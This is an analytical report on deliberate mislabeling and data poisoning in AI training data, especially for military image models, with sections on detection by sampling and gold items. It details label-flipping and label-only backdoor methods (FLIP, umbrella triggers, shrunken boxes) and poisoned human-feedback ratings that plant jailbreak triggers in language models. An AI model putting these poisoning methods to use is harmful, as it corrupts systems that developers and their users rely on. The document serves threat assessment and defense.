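The second premise, knowledge, looks doubtful for crowd workers, who seldom know the end use. Ismail, the Somali transcriber in Kakuma, told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, whose report the Pulitzer Center carried, that he had discussed the recordings with friends but still did not learn their purpose. The clips were a couple of minutes long and unrelated to one another. Kauffman, though, guessed a border or security purpose from a single set of instructions. Online research then showed that GeoHIVE belonged to Maxar Intelligence, now Vantor, which had defense and homeland security contracts,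 though nothing ties the desert images to those contracts. An Appen manager recalled a project that felt like being "part of a war somewhere" but could not get further answers about it.

Managers at some vendors probably know much more. In *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Hovde (2025) points out that labeling vendors often work closely with AI developers during training. The vendors can learn a good deal about the models and which abilities the developers are trying to improve.

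A hostile insider usually has easier ways to do harm than mislabeling data. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* lists espionage, corruption and unauthorized disclosure beside sabotage, and someone who handles military images could copy and sell them. Stolen images are useful to a buyer at once, while the effect of a false label is uncertain, arrives months later, and may vanish when the developer retrains the model on other data. This is a good reason to expect theft more often than deliberate mislabeling. It is less convincing for a foreign intelligence service, which may care more about an enemy's model failing in wartime than about a quick return, and would value an act that looks like a mistake.

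Hovde considers foreign labeling vendors acceptable as long as they gain more from a reputation for good data than from supplying bad data at a government's request. Most vendors probably meet that condition in peacetime, but a government that can close a company or arrest its managers can quickly change that.

The fourth premise, that a saboteur is unlikely to be caught, depends on false labels resembling ordinary mistakes. But vendors already look for ordinary mistakes, and a check can catch a wrong label without establishing why it is wrong. A saboteur who mislabels a lot will probably lose the job for poor quality. Mislabeling only a little, and only where honest colleagues also make mistakes, improves the chance of avoiding detection by an amount that depends on the vendor's checks.

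Few people satisfy all four premises. Anonymous crowd workers are hard to trace, but they know little and rarely control which tasks they get. Cleared annotators know far more, but the government has investigated them and their employer can trace their labels to them. The person most likely to combine access, knowledge and obscurity is someone like a quality manager at a lower-tier supplier, who has read the whole labeling guide, can alter finished work, and may be unknown to the military buyer. So the argument is stronger for people in the middle of the supply chain than for annotators in general.

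### Cheating on commercial platforms

Careless work is well documented. According to Futurism, internal documents obtained by *Inc.* magazine describe how contributors flooded "Bulba Experts", a Scale AI program that trained Google's AI systems, with spam between March 2023 and April 2024. The program was meant to employ authorities in their fields. The spam included gibberish, false information and text generated by GPT. Much of it was plainly deliberate, but nothing suggests that the contributors wanted Google's models to fail.

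The Scale AI files that anyone with the link could open in 2025 also show how the company sorted its contractors. TechRepublic describes spreadsheets that marked people as "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating", and one file titled "move all cheating taskers". Other documents listed contractors whom the company had "mistakenly banned", so Scale AI sometimes accused the wrong people even of ordinary cheating. These were commercial projects, so the files are weak evidence about the vetted staff at the company's St. Louis center.

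Common cheating makes rare sabotage harder to recognize. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 annotators cheat, one is a saboteur, and their labels look alike. If the vendor flags all 51, each has about a 2 percent chance of being the saboteur. The vendor has little commercial reason to investigate further, so it will probably dismiss all 51 for poor quality and replace their labels. This removes the damage it has found but leaves no record of the sabotage.

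### Documented sabotage outside the military

People have deliberately given false labels to change a model's behavior. The best example is Gmail's spam filter, which learns partly from users who report messages as spam or not spam. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, describes spammer groups that reported huge numbers of their own messages as "not spam" so that the filter would let more through. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein, who worked on Google's defenses against abuse, also describes a group from the forum 4chan that tried to lower the CNN app's ranking with thousands of one-star ratings.

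In both cases, submitting false labels took almost no effort, and the people who did it had not been hired. The spammers also gained directly and could see whether their messages were getting through. An annotator who mislabels a launcher rarely gets such feedback. The Gmail case shows that deliberate mislabeling is a practical tactic, but not that paid annotators often use it.

The nearest case involving an insider comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. ByteDance dismissed an intern in August 2024 and said the intern had "maliciously interfered" with model training for a research project, according to Tech.co's *TikTok Parent ByteDance Fired an Intern for Sabotaging AI Training*. The company then sued the former intern, a doctoral student, for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) and a public apology. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024)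 reports the company's claim that the intern tampered with the project in June and July out of dissatisfaction with how it allocated resources.

How much harm this did is unclear. The headline of *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'* (Rogelberg, 2024) puts the damage at $10 million. According to Insurance Journal (2024), ByteDance called the rumors about its losses seriously exaggerated and said its official projects and other business were unaffected. The former intern did not respond to Reuters' request for comment, and the details of the tampering remain one side's allegations in a lawsuit.

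If ByteDance's account is right, the case supports parts of the insider argument. A junior person had access, knew what would hurt the project and acted on a workplace grievance, with no ideology or foreign government involved. Screening for foreign ties would not have detected that motive. But the intern allegedly changed code rather than labels, which fits the objection that insiders have easier ways to do harm.

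### Official claims and the military record

Some official statements go further than this record. In guidance on AI supply chains from October 2025, Australia's cyber security agency, the NSA and other partners wrote that joint reporting had "confirmed that adversarial actors are already poisoning AI training data". The phrase refers to deliberate poisoning, since the guidance lists inaccurate labeling separately, as unintentional. The guidance adds that other research from 2025 found several organizations had been victims.

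The joint reporting is probably NSA's May 2025 guidance, *AI Data Security*, whose advice on hashes and signatures appears in the first section. It says in general terms that malicious actors use data poisoning and cites research and attack classifications, but it names no attacker, victim or date. Its most specific evidence concerns what attackers could do, such as slipping false edits into as much as 6.5 percent of Wikipedia just before someone copies the site for training. The agencies may know of secret incidents, but "confirmed" is too strong for what they have published.

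The other research is probably a survey of about 3,000 security managers in the United States and Britain. Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks* reported that 26 percent said their organizations had suffered data poisoning. The polling company Censuswide ran the survey for ISMS.online, which sells a compliance platform, according to Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Rising Tide of Cyberattacks Involving AI* (2025). The figure is hard to believe as a count of proven attacks, because many organizations buy their models ready-made and the Australian guidance warns that poisoning can be hard to detect. Some respondents may have counted attempts, suspicions or data that was merely bad.

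Hovde's paper raises the same fear about labeling vendors, warning that one controlled by a foreign competitor could poison training data and, in the worst case, sabotage American AI progress. The paper gives no example of a vendor that has done this.

As of December 2026, no confirmed case of deliberate mislabeling in a military dataset is public. The investigations of Maven's crowd work and Appen's language contracts found secrecy and uneasy workers, but no false labels. The lack of public cases is some evidence against frequent, crude sabotage, which would probably have led to at least one dismissal, lawsuit or leak by now. It is much weaker evidence against a few carefully chosen false labels. A vendor might record those as poor-quality work, a military program might keep the discovery secret, or nobody might have noticed them.

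## What wrong labels do to a model

The harm from wrong labels depends more on which examples are mislabeled than on how many. An image model can learn well from data in which most labels are random, but a few hundred false labels concentrated on one kind of vehicle may leave it unable to recognize that vehicle reliably.

Researchers study these effects through label flipping, a form of data poisoning that changes the labels but not the images or text. An attacker may want to make the whole model worse or make it fail on one class. The most ambitious aim is a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a chosen feature, called the trigger. Nearly all the evidence comes from laboratory experiments on public datasets, which show that these attacks can work but not whether any has happened in a military program.

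### Random errors

The flip rate is the share of training labels that someone has changed to a wrong class. Changing 50,000 labels out of a million gives a flip rate of 5 percent. Honest work may contain as many errors. Enabled Intelligence, for example, advertises an accuracy of about 95 percent.

Deep networks, the many-layered models behind most image recognition, tolerate far more than this when the errors are random. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) tested this by adding randomly labeled images to a set of correctly labeled ones. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a network trained with 100 randomly labeled images for every correct one still classified over 90 percent correctly. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy was above 85 percent with ten random labels per correct one. The network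 also tolerated five random labels per correct one on ImageNet, a much harder collection of photographs.

The label counts explain the MNIST result. For each image, a hundred random labels give every digit about ten, and the one correct label raises the right digit's count to about 11. This small lead adds up across thousands of images, while the random errors push the model's parameters in different directions and mostly cancel out.

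Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved a general version. Suppose there are K classes, and each label is wrong with probability ρ, with errors spread evenly over the other K − 1 classes. The right class keeps a share 1 − ρ of the labels, and each wrong class gets ρ/(K − 1). The right class remains the most common if

1 − ρ > ρ/(K − 1), or equivalently ρ < (K − 1)/K

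The limit is 90 percent wrong labels with ten classes, and just over 98 percent with the 60 classes of xView, the public satellite dataset. Below the limit, certain kinds of deep network approach the best possible accuracy as the training set grows.

Rare military classes may not have enough correctly labeled data to offset wrong labels. In one MNIST experiment by Rolnick and colleagues, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90 percent accuracy when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were 50. They added wrong labels without removing any correct ones, but an annotator who mislabels an image adds a wrong example and removes a correct one. They found that losing correct examples hurts more than gaining wrong ones.

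When Rolnick and colleagues made some wrong labels more common than others, the network still did well until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the right one. This is reassuring about honest annotators, who tend to confuse particular pairs of vehicles but usually label more of them correctly than incorrectly.

Tolerance of wrong labels also varies between models. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), flipping 20 percent of MNIST labels lowered the accuracy of logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, by 7 percentage points. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, lost less than one point. *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025) found two deep image networks "quite fragile" at classifying malware, while a simpler network held up well.

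*Mitigating the Impact of Prominent Position Shift in Drone-based RGBT Object Detection* (2025) calls label errors more severe in object detection than in classification, because detectors learn positions as well as classes. It studies drones whose visible and thermal images are misaligned, which makes every bounding box inaccurate for one of the two cameras and leaves no accurate boxes for that camera to outweigh the bad ones.

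Even so, one careless annotator is unlikely to do much damage to a common class. If someone who produced 0.4 percent of the labels, the average share estimated earlier for Scale AI's St. Louis center, answered at random, the model would probably perform about as well. But Rolnick and colleagues assumed that wrong labels came from a random process and did not test labels chosen to do harm.

### Errors chosen to do the most damage

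An attacker who wants to hurt the whole model can do more damage by choosing which labels to flip than by flipping them at random. Finding the most damaging flips means solving one optimization problem inside another. For any set of labels, the developer's training will find the parameters that fit them best, so the attacker looks for the flips that will make the trained model do worst on correctly labeled examples it has not seen.

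In symbols, let u be a list of N zeros and ones that marks which of the N training labels to flip, and let m be the number of flips the attacker can make:

choose u, with Σᵢ uᵢ = m, to maximize (1/n) Σⱼ ℓ(θ*(u); xⱼ, yⱼ)

where θ*(u) is the θ that minimizes (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, ỹᵢ(u))

Here ℓ is the loss on a single example, θ are the model's parameters, and ỹᵢ(u) is training label i after the flips. The n examples in the upper line are a separate, correctly labeled set that the attacker uses to measure the damage. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes data poisoning in general as a two-level problem like this one. Researchers could solve the developer's half exactly for the simple models they studied early on, but they have to approximate it for neural networks.

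For an attacker, finding the most harmful set of labels to flip is hard even in a tiny dataset, because there are more than 10²⁰ ways to pick 20 labels out of 100. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) therefore uses a shortcut. Its algorithm tries flipping each label in turn, retrains the model each time, and keeps the flip that does the most harm. It then repeats the search on the remaining labels. Choosing 20 flips out of 100 this way takes 1,810 training runs, which is easy for a small model but impractical for a large detector.

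The researchers tested the label-flipping attack on three tasks: classifying breast tumors, telling the handwritten digits 1 and 7 apart, and filtering spam. The model was a linear classifier, which separates two classes with a straight boundary, trained on only 100 examples. They repeated each test on ten random splits of the data. Flipping 20 percent of the labels multiplied the average error rate by 2.8 for tumors, 6.0 for digits and 4.5 for spam.

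These effects are large, but the attacker had the strong advantage of knowing the training data, the learning algorithm and the features it used. Paudice and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic and present the results as a worst case. The multiples can also be misleading, since a sixfold increase might raise an error rate from 1 percent to 6 percent and leave the model usable.

*Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies an attacker with even more information, who watches the model's parameters during training and picks new labels to flip at every step. Chosen flips did substantially more damage than the same number of random ones, and altering 5 percent of labels could be enough to reduce accuracy or make training unstable. A labeling vendor would find this attack hard to copy because it normally delivers its labels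 before training starts and does not observe the training.

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi split the flip rate into two factors, ρ = k × b, where k is the share of the data the attacker can alter and b is the share of those labels that the attacker flips. An attacker who controls 5 percent of the labels and flips them all has the same flip rate as one who controls half and flips one in ten. They found that wider access can do more damage at the same flip rate, presumably because it gives the attacker more labels to choose from. This gives a buyer another reason to worry more about a quality manager who can edit every batch than about a single annotator.

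If a saboteur lowers a model's overall accuracy, the developer will probably notice, and a model that scores badly on everything does not get deployed.

### Mislabeling one class

Targeted mislabeling is label flipping confined to chosen examples, so that the model fails on one class or situation and works elsewhere. Suppose a dataset has a million labeled objects, of which 500 are missile launchers, and someone labels 200 of the launchers "truck". The flip rate is 0.02 percent for the whole dataset but 40 percent for launchers.

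If four in ten clearly visible launchers in the training data are labeled "truck", the model might still identify a launcher that the sensor sees clearly. The output with the lowest loss is 60 percent "launcher" and 40 percent "truck", so "launcher" gets the higher score. But a detector usually reports an object only if its confidence passes a threshold. If the operators set the threshold at 70 percent, the launcher may never appear on their screen.

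The model is easier to corrupt on blurred images, because some real trucks look the same as launchers. For example, the model might be unable to tell 100 blurred launchers from 60 blurred trucks. With correct labels, "launcher" outnumbers "truck" 100 to 60, so the model classifies all 160 images as launchers. If the saboteur relabels 40 of the launchers as trucks, "truck" outnumbers "launcher" 100 to 60, and the model classifies all 160 images as trucks.

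The saboteur can also concentrate the false labels on one situation. If 220 of the 500 launchers stand in snow, 200 false labels can cover 91 percent of those 220. The model would probably learn to classify launchers in snow as trucks but still recognize launchers elsewhere.

None of this would change the overall score much. If a class makes up a share β of the test examples, misclassifying all of them lowers accuracy by at most β. For the launchers that is 0.05 percentage points, less than the expected difference between two training runs on the same data.

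*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2026) states this bound and illustrates it with sound recordings of traffic in Melbourne. The dataset had about 9,600 recordings, and Dahme relabeled 48 of the truck recordings as "car". After training, the model classed 95.7 percent of trucks in the test set as cars, and its overall accuracy was 87.6 percent before and after the attack. The 48 labels were 0.5 percent of the dataset but about 26 percent of the trucks used in training.

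The experiment illustrates the arithmetic well but is weak evidence of how few labels an attacker needs. About 84 percent of the recordings were of cars, so a program that always answered "car" would have scored almost as well as the model. Trucks made up only 2.7 percent. If the original model had recognized them, misclassifying nearly all of them after the attack should have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points. Accuracy did not change, so the original model may never have been good at recognizing trucks. The largest version of the attack also flipped 192 truck labels, more than the roughly 182 trucks Dahme reports in the training set.

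Wrong labels can make a model miss rare classes entirely, even when no attacker is involved. *Rethinking Noise-Robust Training for Frozen Vision Foundation Models* (2026) tested training methods meant to resist wrong labels, using medical images in which some classes were much rarer than others. When 40 percent of the labels were wrong, with errors that depended on the class, a model trained with one method found none of the examples in three rare classes, though its overall accuracy was still 68 percent. A developer who chose this method to guard against bad labels could have made the problem worse for the classes with the least data.

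Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues at the Dutch research organization TNO doubt that targeted mislabeling would work against armed forces. They argue in *AutoDetect* (2025) that extensive testing would reveal a model that always fails on one class. This is a good objection if the testers score every class separately and have enough reliable examples of each. It is less convincing if the model fails only on launchers in snow, which would just lower the launcher score, or if the same saboteur labeled the test set.

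A single annotator could place 200 false labels if the vendor assigned work by category, but would not see enough launchers to do so if the vendor assigned images at random.

### Backdoors made from labels alone

A backdoor is more useful to an enemy than a general weakness, because the model passes its tests and fails only when the trigger appears. Attackers normally plant one by adding the trigger to some training images and changing their labels, so an annotator who cannot edit images would seem unable to do this.

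*Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) showed that an attacker can plant a hidden trigger in a model by changing only the labels in its training data. The paper's method, FLIP, assumes that the attacker supplies labels, for instance through a crowd-work platform, while the buyer keeps full control of the images. In the main experiment, the goal was to make a model classify a truck as a deer whenever the picture contained a faint wave pattern, even though no training image contained that pattern.

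The attacker first trains private models on images that contain the trigger, with the trucks labeled "deer", and records how the models' parameters change. A program then searches for labels that would change a model's parameters in nearly the same way when the images are clean. The program flips only the labels for which this search most strongly favors a wrong class. When the buyer trains a model on the flipped labels, its parameters change in roughly the same way as the private models' did, and it learns the same backdoor.

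The attack's success depends heavily on which images are mislabeled. With 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training labels flipped, FLIP succeeded on 99.4 percent of trucks with the trigger. Flipping 1,000 labels at random within a class succeeded 16 percent of the time, and choosing the images whose pixels most resembled the trigger raised that only to 18 percent.

The table gives FLIP's results for the wave pattern. Accuracy is measured on images without the trigger, and the last three columns give the attack's success when the attacker has seen all, 40 percent or 20 percent of the training images.

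| Labels changed | Accuracy | Success, all images seen | Success, 40% seen | Success, 20% seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4% | 0.1% | – | – |
| 300 (0.6%) | 92.1% | 55% | 29% | 7% |
| 500 (1%) | 91.7% | 87% | 45% | 11% |
| 1,000 (2%) | 90.7% | 99% | 63% | 16% |
| 1,500 (3%) | 89.9% | 99.8% | 74% | 22% |

The attacker therefore mainly needs to know the data. Someone who sees only 0.4 percent of a dataset is unlikely to be able to plant this kind of backdoor, but a vendor that holds every image could. Knowing the buyer's exact model matters less. When the buyer's network had more than 20 times as many parameters as the one Jha and colleagues used to prepare the labels, flipping 1,500 labels still succeeded 98 percent of the time.

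Success fell to 40 percent when the buyer started from a large pretrained model and trained only its last layer on the poisoned labels. Many developers now build on pretrained models, so this result may reflect current practice better than the headline figure. The attack was also weaker on some larger networks and harder datasets, and it mostly failed when the trigger was three altered pixels. Jha and colleagues tried three existing defenses. Two usually failed to stop the attack, but the third, SPECTRE, which looks for statistical outliers inside the trained model, cut success to about 1 percent.

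Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, repeated part of Jha and colleagues' work. With 3 percent of labels flipped, they got the same 99.7 percent success rate for the wave pattern. For a different trigger, made of small black-and-white patches, Jha and colleagues had reported 99.9 percent success with 1,500 flips, but Dey and Islam got only 32 percent in a single run. The basic finding holds, but how well the attack works can depend heavily on details such as the trigger.

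Of the 1,500 labels that FLIP changed, 1,297 were on trucks. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of trucks, so an attack on 3 percent of the dataset mislabeled about 26 percent of one class, mostly as deer. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would probably miss the attack, but anyone who looked through a few dozen of the truck images would have noticed it. An attack that mislabeled one type of armored vehicle as another would be harder to spot by eye.

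An enemy would also have to get the trigger in front of the sensor. The wave pattern slightly changes nearly every pixel, so the enemy would have to alter the image after the camera has taken it. Liezenga and colleagues consider that unrealistic against military systems, which have strict cybersecurity. A practical trigger would have to be physical.

### Attacks on object detectors

*ODPure* (2026) lists three ways a detector with a backdoor can fail. It can give an object the wrong class, miss it, or report an object that isn't there. An annotator can teach the detector these errors by choosing a wrong class, leaving out a box, or drawing a box where there is no object.

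*CIS-BA* (Zhao, Lang and colleagues, 2025) describes a physical trigger that needs no changes to the training images. In its scenario, which is close to a military buyer's, the developer audits the data and outsources only the annotation. The trigger is an arrangement of two objects, in this case a person under an open umbrella. The attacker searches COCO, the collection of everyday photographs, for images that already show this arrangement, and in each one either labels the person "stop sign" or deletes the person's box.

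This affected 1,779 of 118,287 training images, or 1.5 percent. The researchers trained two widely used detectors on the altered labels and filmed people with umbrellas in different light, at different distances and from different angles. On average, the attacks worked in at least 98.8 percent of frames when the person held the umbrella steady, and at least 95.4 percent when its position varied. On ordinary photographs, detection scores fell by at most 0.9 points. When a person and an umbrella were near each other but not in the chosen arrangement, the backdoor went off by mistake in up to 3.9 percent of frames on average.

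The attacker needs broad access to the dataset because the matching images are scattered throughout it. A false label such as "stop sign" on a person is also obvious, and *ShrinkBox* (2025) points out that missing boxes and plainly wrong classes are easy to find in an inspection.

*ShrinkBox* tests a subtler error, in which the label has the right class but the box is too small. A car's collision-avoidance system may use the size of a box to judge distance, so a smaller box makes the vehicle ahead seem farther away. The attack succeeded 96.4 percent of the time with a negligible effect on ordinary detection scores. An annotator could not carry it out alone, because it also requires a trigger in the training images, but it shows that boxes deserve as much attention as class names. Under the rule xView's reviewers used, a box drawn inside the correct one with only 60 percent of its area would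 still count as a match.

Results on military vehicles are much less alarming. Liezenga and colleagues collected 1,456 images of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks, added a small colored patch to some of them, and changed the labels in those images to "military truck". With 20 percent of the training images poisoned, the patch fooled the detector at most 10 percent of the time. The attack's highest success rate, 52 percent, required poisoning 40 percent of the images, and the detector's score on clean images fell from 94 to about 72, a drop that a developer would almost certainly notice.

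Even those successes may not have come from the patch, because the detector often misclassified clean images as military trucks as frequently as patched ones. So many training images were wrongly labeled as trucks that the detector had apparently learned to associate thousands of ordinary features with trucks. The wrong labels therefore caused the errors, with little contribution from the backdoor.

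Zhao and colleagues relabeled 1,779 images in their successful attack on COCO, at least six times as many as were poisoned in the failed attack on military detectors. Those 1,779 images were only 1.5 percent of COCO, while 20 percent of the TNO dataset is at most 291 images. The triggers also differed, since a person under an umbrella is a much larger and more consistent feature than a small patch. The two results therefore don't show that military detectors are harder to poison. Liezenga and colleagues say that researchers need larger and more representative military datasets before they can judge the risk properly.

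These experiments also leave out overhead imagery. COCO consists of everyday photographs, the test videos came from a phone, and *ShrinkBox* concerns driving. In a satellite image, a vehicle may be only a dozen pixels long, which leaves less detail for a model to use as a trigger but also makes false labels more believable. Nobody appears to have published a label-only backdoor test on a large satellite dataset such as xView, so the success rates above are at best a rough guide for NGA's models.

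### Poisoned ratings of language-model answers

Human ratings of a language model's answers are labels too, and a rater can falsify them by choosing the worse answer. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists preference alignment, the training stage that uses these ratings, among the points where an attacker could poison a language model, and notes that systematic research on the subject is limited.

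The simplest attack flips existing ratings. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) selected pairs of answers in which people had preferred the shorter one, then marked the longer one as preferred. The trained model gave longer answers, and its safety behavior stayed largely intact. Longer answers are mostly a nuisance, but a similar attack on a model that summarizes intelligence reports might teach it to prefer confident summaries to cautious ones.

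*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) tests how a dishonest rater could plant a backdoor in a model. The rater writes requests for harmful content, adds a secret word to them, and marks the harmful answer as the better one. The aim is to make the model obey such requests when they contain the word and refuse them otherwise. Poisoning 0.5 percent of the ratings was enough to mislead the separate model that learns to predict raters' choices, and its accuracy at recognizing the harmful answer fell from 75 to 44 percent when the secret word was present.

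The backdoor did not easily survive the next step, in which developers train the language model itself against those predictions. For it to survive, the rater had to poison about 5 percent of the data. In a project with 50 equally busy raters, each supplies 2 percent, so three would have to cooperate. This attacker also writes the requests, which many raters cannot do. A rater who only chooses between two answers cannot insert a secret word and would need a trigger that already occurs in the requests, such as the name of a place or a weapon.

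### Counts and percentages

A 2025 experiment cast doubt on the idea that a bigger training dataset is safer from poisoning, which security advice often suggests by expressing poisoning as a percentage of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions reported the experiment in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

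Researchers trained language models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included poisoned documents, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training text. About 250 were enough to make every model produce gibberish after the phrase, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

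This is probably because clean text almost never contains the trigger phrase. Adding more clean documents makes the 250 poisoned ones a smaller share of the data, but it adds almost no examples of the phrase followed by normal text to counteract them.

Correct labels usually contradict flipped ones. Each correctly labeled launcher pushes the model away from calling launchers trucks. If images that look alike have m false labels and c correct ones, the model's best output is a probability of m/(m + c) for the false class. In the earlier example, 200 false labels and 300 correct ones give 40 percent. If the developer adds 4,500 correctly labeled launchers, the probability falls to 4 percent.

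But collecting more images of other objects would not help, because the harm depends on the false labels' share of the images that resemble the target. If the dataset grows from one million objects to ten million and still has only 500 launchers, 200 false labels do about as much harm as before, even though they are now 0.002 percent of the data. For a class that stays rare, the number of false labels needed to do a given amount of harm can therefore look constant as the dataset grows.

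The attacker in the document experiment also wrote whole documents, including a trigger that occurred nowhere else, while an annotator can only pick from a fixed list of classes for images that someone else chose. Producing gibberish is also a simpler behavior to learn than confusing two particular vehicles. Souly and colleagues saw a similar pattern in fine-tuning, a later and smaller round of training that is closer to how developers use labeled examples, but the attacker again supplied both the inputs and the answers.

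The umbrella attack is an intermediate case. Its trigger already occurs in the training images, and the attacker mislabels the images that show it, so few correct labels contradict the false ones. Zhao and colleagues found that the attack became reliable once it affected about 0.9 percent of the images, or some 1,060. They tested only one dataset size, so nobody knows whether a dataset ten times as large would need ten times as many false labels or about the same number.

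A buyer who sets a limit on label errors should therefore set one for each important class and, where there are enough examples, for conditions such as snow or darkness. A limit of 1 percent for the whole dataset would allow 10,000 wrong labels in a million, so the dataset could meet it even if all 500 launchers were mislabeled.

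## How far checking can find bad labels

A buyer who sets a limit on wrong launcher labels has to measure how many there are, and every method misses some kinds of false label. The earlier example, in which someone labels 200 of 500 missile launchers "truck" in a dataset of a million objects, is a useful test of each method.

### Honest errors in well-known datasets

An inspector has to tell deliberately false labels from honest mistakes, which are common even in datasets that researchers have used for years. In 2021 Curtis Northcutt and colleagues reported errors in several famous test sets. One was a set of IMDB film reviews labeled favorable or unfavorable, in which 499 of 24,799 labels, or 2 percent, were wrong, according to *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024). That paper treats error rates of 5 and 10 percent as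 common.

Newer measurements of object-detection datasets show higher error rates. When Penquitt and colleagues relabeled four of them in 2026, experts searched a sample of images for objects that the original annotators had missed. The annotators had missed 11 percent of objects in Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, and 13 percent in COCO and 19 percent in Pascal VOC, both collections of everyday photographs. The figure for KITTI was 42 percent, but it includes regions that the original rules excluded. Seriously wrong class names were much rarer, at 1 to 4 percent.

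This difference helps a saboteur, for whom leaving out the box around a launcher is safer than labeling the launcher "truck", because reviewers see missing boxes all the time. After careful relabeling, 4 to 12 percent of objects were still missing from the labels, and the rate of wrong class names had not measurably fallen.

Nogueira, Diaconu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Benchmark for Label Noise Estimation and Ranking in Remote Sensing*, cite estimates that 8 to 38.5 percent of labels in real-world datasets in general are wrong. No armed force appears to have published a measured error rate for its own training data. The calculations below assume that 5 percent of labels are wrong, in line with the accuracy Enabled Intelligence advertises.

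### Auditing a sample

If the buyer's experts check 10,000 of the million labels at random, they can expect to find about 500 honest errors and two of the 200 false labels. They have a 13 percent chance of finding none of the false labels. Two launchers labeled "truck" would not look suspicious among 500 other mistakes.

The experts do far better by checking 50 of the 500 launchers. About 20 of the 50 would have false labels, while an honest error rate of 5 percent would produce only two or three.

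But the experts first have to find the launchers. If they draw only from objects labeled "launcher", they see just the 300 correct ones, because the other 200 are labeled "truck". If the dataset has 100,000 objects labeled "truck", checking a random 1,000 of them turns up two false labels on average. The buyer therefore needs a list of launchers that does not come from the vendor's labels. It could use images of bases where analysts already know there are launchers, or photographs of launchers it parked on a test range.

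Factories have long used a method called acceptance sampling to decide whether to take delivery of a batch, and Klie and colleagues propose it for labels. The US military first used it for equipment it was buying. The inspector checks n items and rejects the batch if more than c are wrong. The buyer chooses n and c to satisfy two conditions:

P(X ≤ c; pₐ) ≥ 1 − α and P(X ≤ c; pᵣ) ≤ β

Here X is the number of wrong labels in the sample, pₐ is an error rate the buyer would accept, and pᵣ is one it wants to reject. The buyer accepts a risk α of rejecting a good batch and a risk β of accepting a bad one. In the strict setting, a batch with 1 percent errors should pass at least 99 percent of the time, and a batch with 3 percent errors should pass at most 10 percent of the time. Under one such plan, the buyer checks 428 labels in a batch of 1,000 and rejects the batch if more than eight are wrong.

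Inspectors can save work by checking items one at a time and stopping as soon as the answer is clear. Klie and colleagues simulated this on CoNLL 2003, a collection of news text in which 6.4 percent of sentences had errors. Under the strict setting, the one-at-a-time plan required checking 92 sentences on average, compared with 585 for a fixed-size plan.

Acceptance sampling is a cheap way to catch a careless vendor, but it does almost nothing against targeted mislabeling. Adding 200 false labels to a set of a million would raise a 5 percent error rate to 5.02 percent. A sample of 10,000 measures that rate to within about 0.4 percentage points, at 95 percent confidence. To narrow the margin to 0.02 points, experts would have to check about 820,000 of the million labels.

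Rare objects also tend to cluster, which makes them easier for a sample to miss. Klie and colleagues advise sampling whole images instead of single boxes, because mistakes within an image are often related. Lam and colleagues did this for xView, with experts labeling 24 of more than 1,400 one-square-kilometer chips. If all the launchers in such a dataset were in ten chips, a random sample of 24 would miss all ten about 84 percent of the time.

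### Gold items

A gold item is a task with a known answer that the vendor mixes in unannounced to test annotators. If gold items make up a share g of the work, and an annotator falsifies m items without knowing which are gold, the chance of never falsifying a gold item is

(1 − g)ᵐ

If 5 percent of items are gold items, whose correct labels are already known, an annotator who falsifies 20 items at random has about a 36 percent chance (0.95²⁰) of falsifying no gold items. For 200 falsified items, the chance is less than one in 20,000, so gold items are much more likely to expose someone who mislabels many items than someone who mislabels a few.

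Even the 36 percent figure makes the check look more effective than it is, because it assumes that the vendor investigates every wrong answer to a gold item. An honest annotator with a 5 percent error rate who labels 10,000 items will see 500 gold items and get about 25 wrong. A saboteur who falsifies 20 items adds an average of one more wrong gold answer, which a vendor that looks only at each person's gold score will not notice.

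Vendors often use fewer gold items than this. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) reports a rule of thumb from earlier research that the number of gold items should be about the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. For 10,000 labels that is 100 gold items, or 1 percent, and a worker who falsifies 20 labels has an 82 percent chance that none of them is on a gold item. The rule is meant for estimating a worker's average quality and is reasonable for that, but it provides too few gold items to reliably catch someone who falsifies a few chosen labels.

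If no gold item shows a launcher, a saboteur who mislabels only launchers always escapes detection. The vendor can fix this by choosing gold items from every class. If one launcher in five is a gold item, the chance of falsifying 20 launchers without hitting one falls to about 1 percent. But the vendor must be sure that these gold items really are launchers, and such examples are, again, hard to find.

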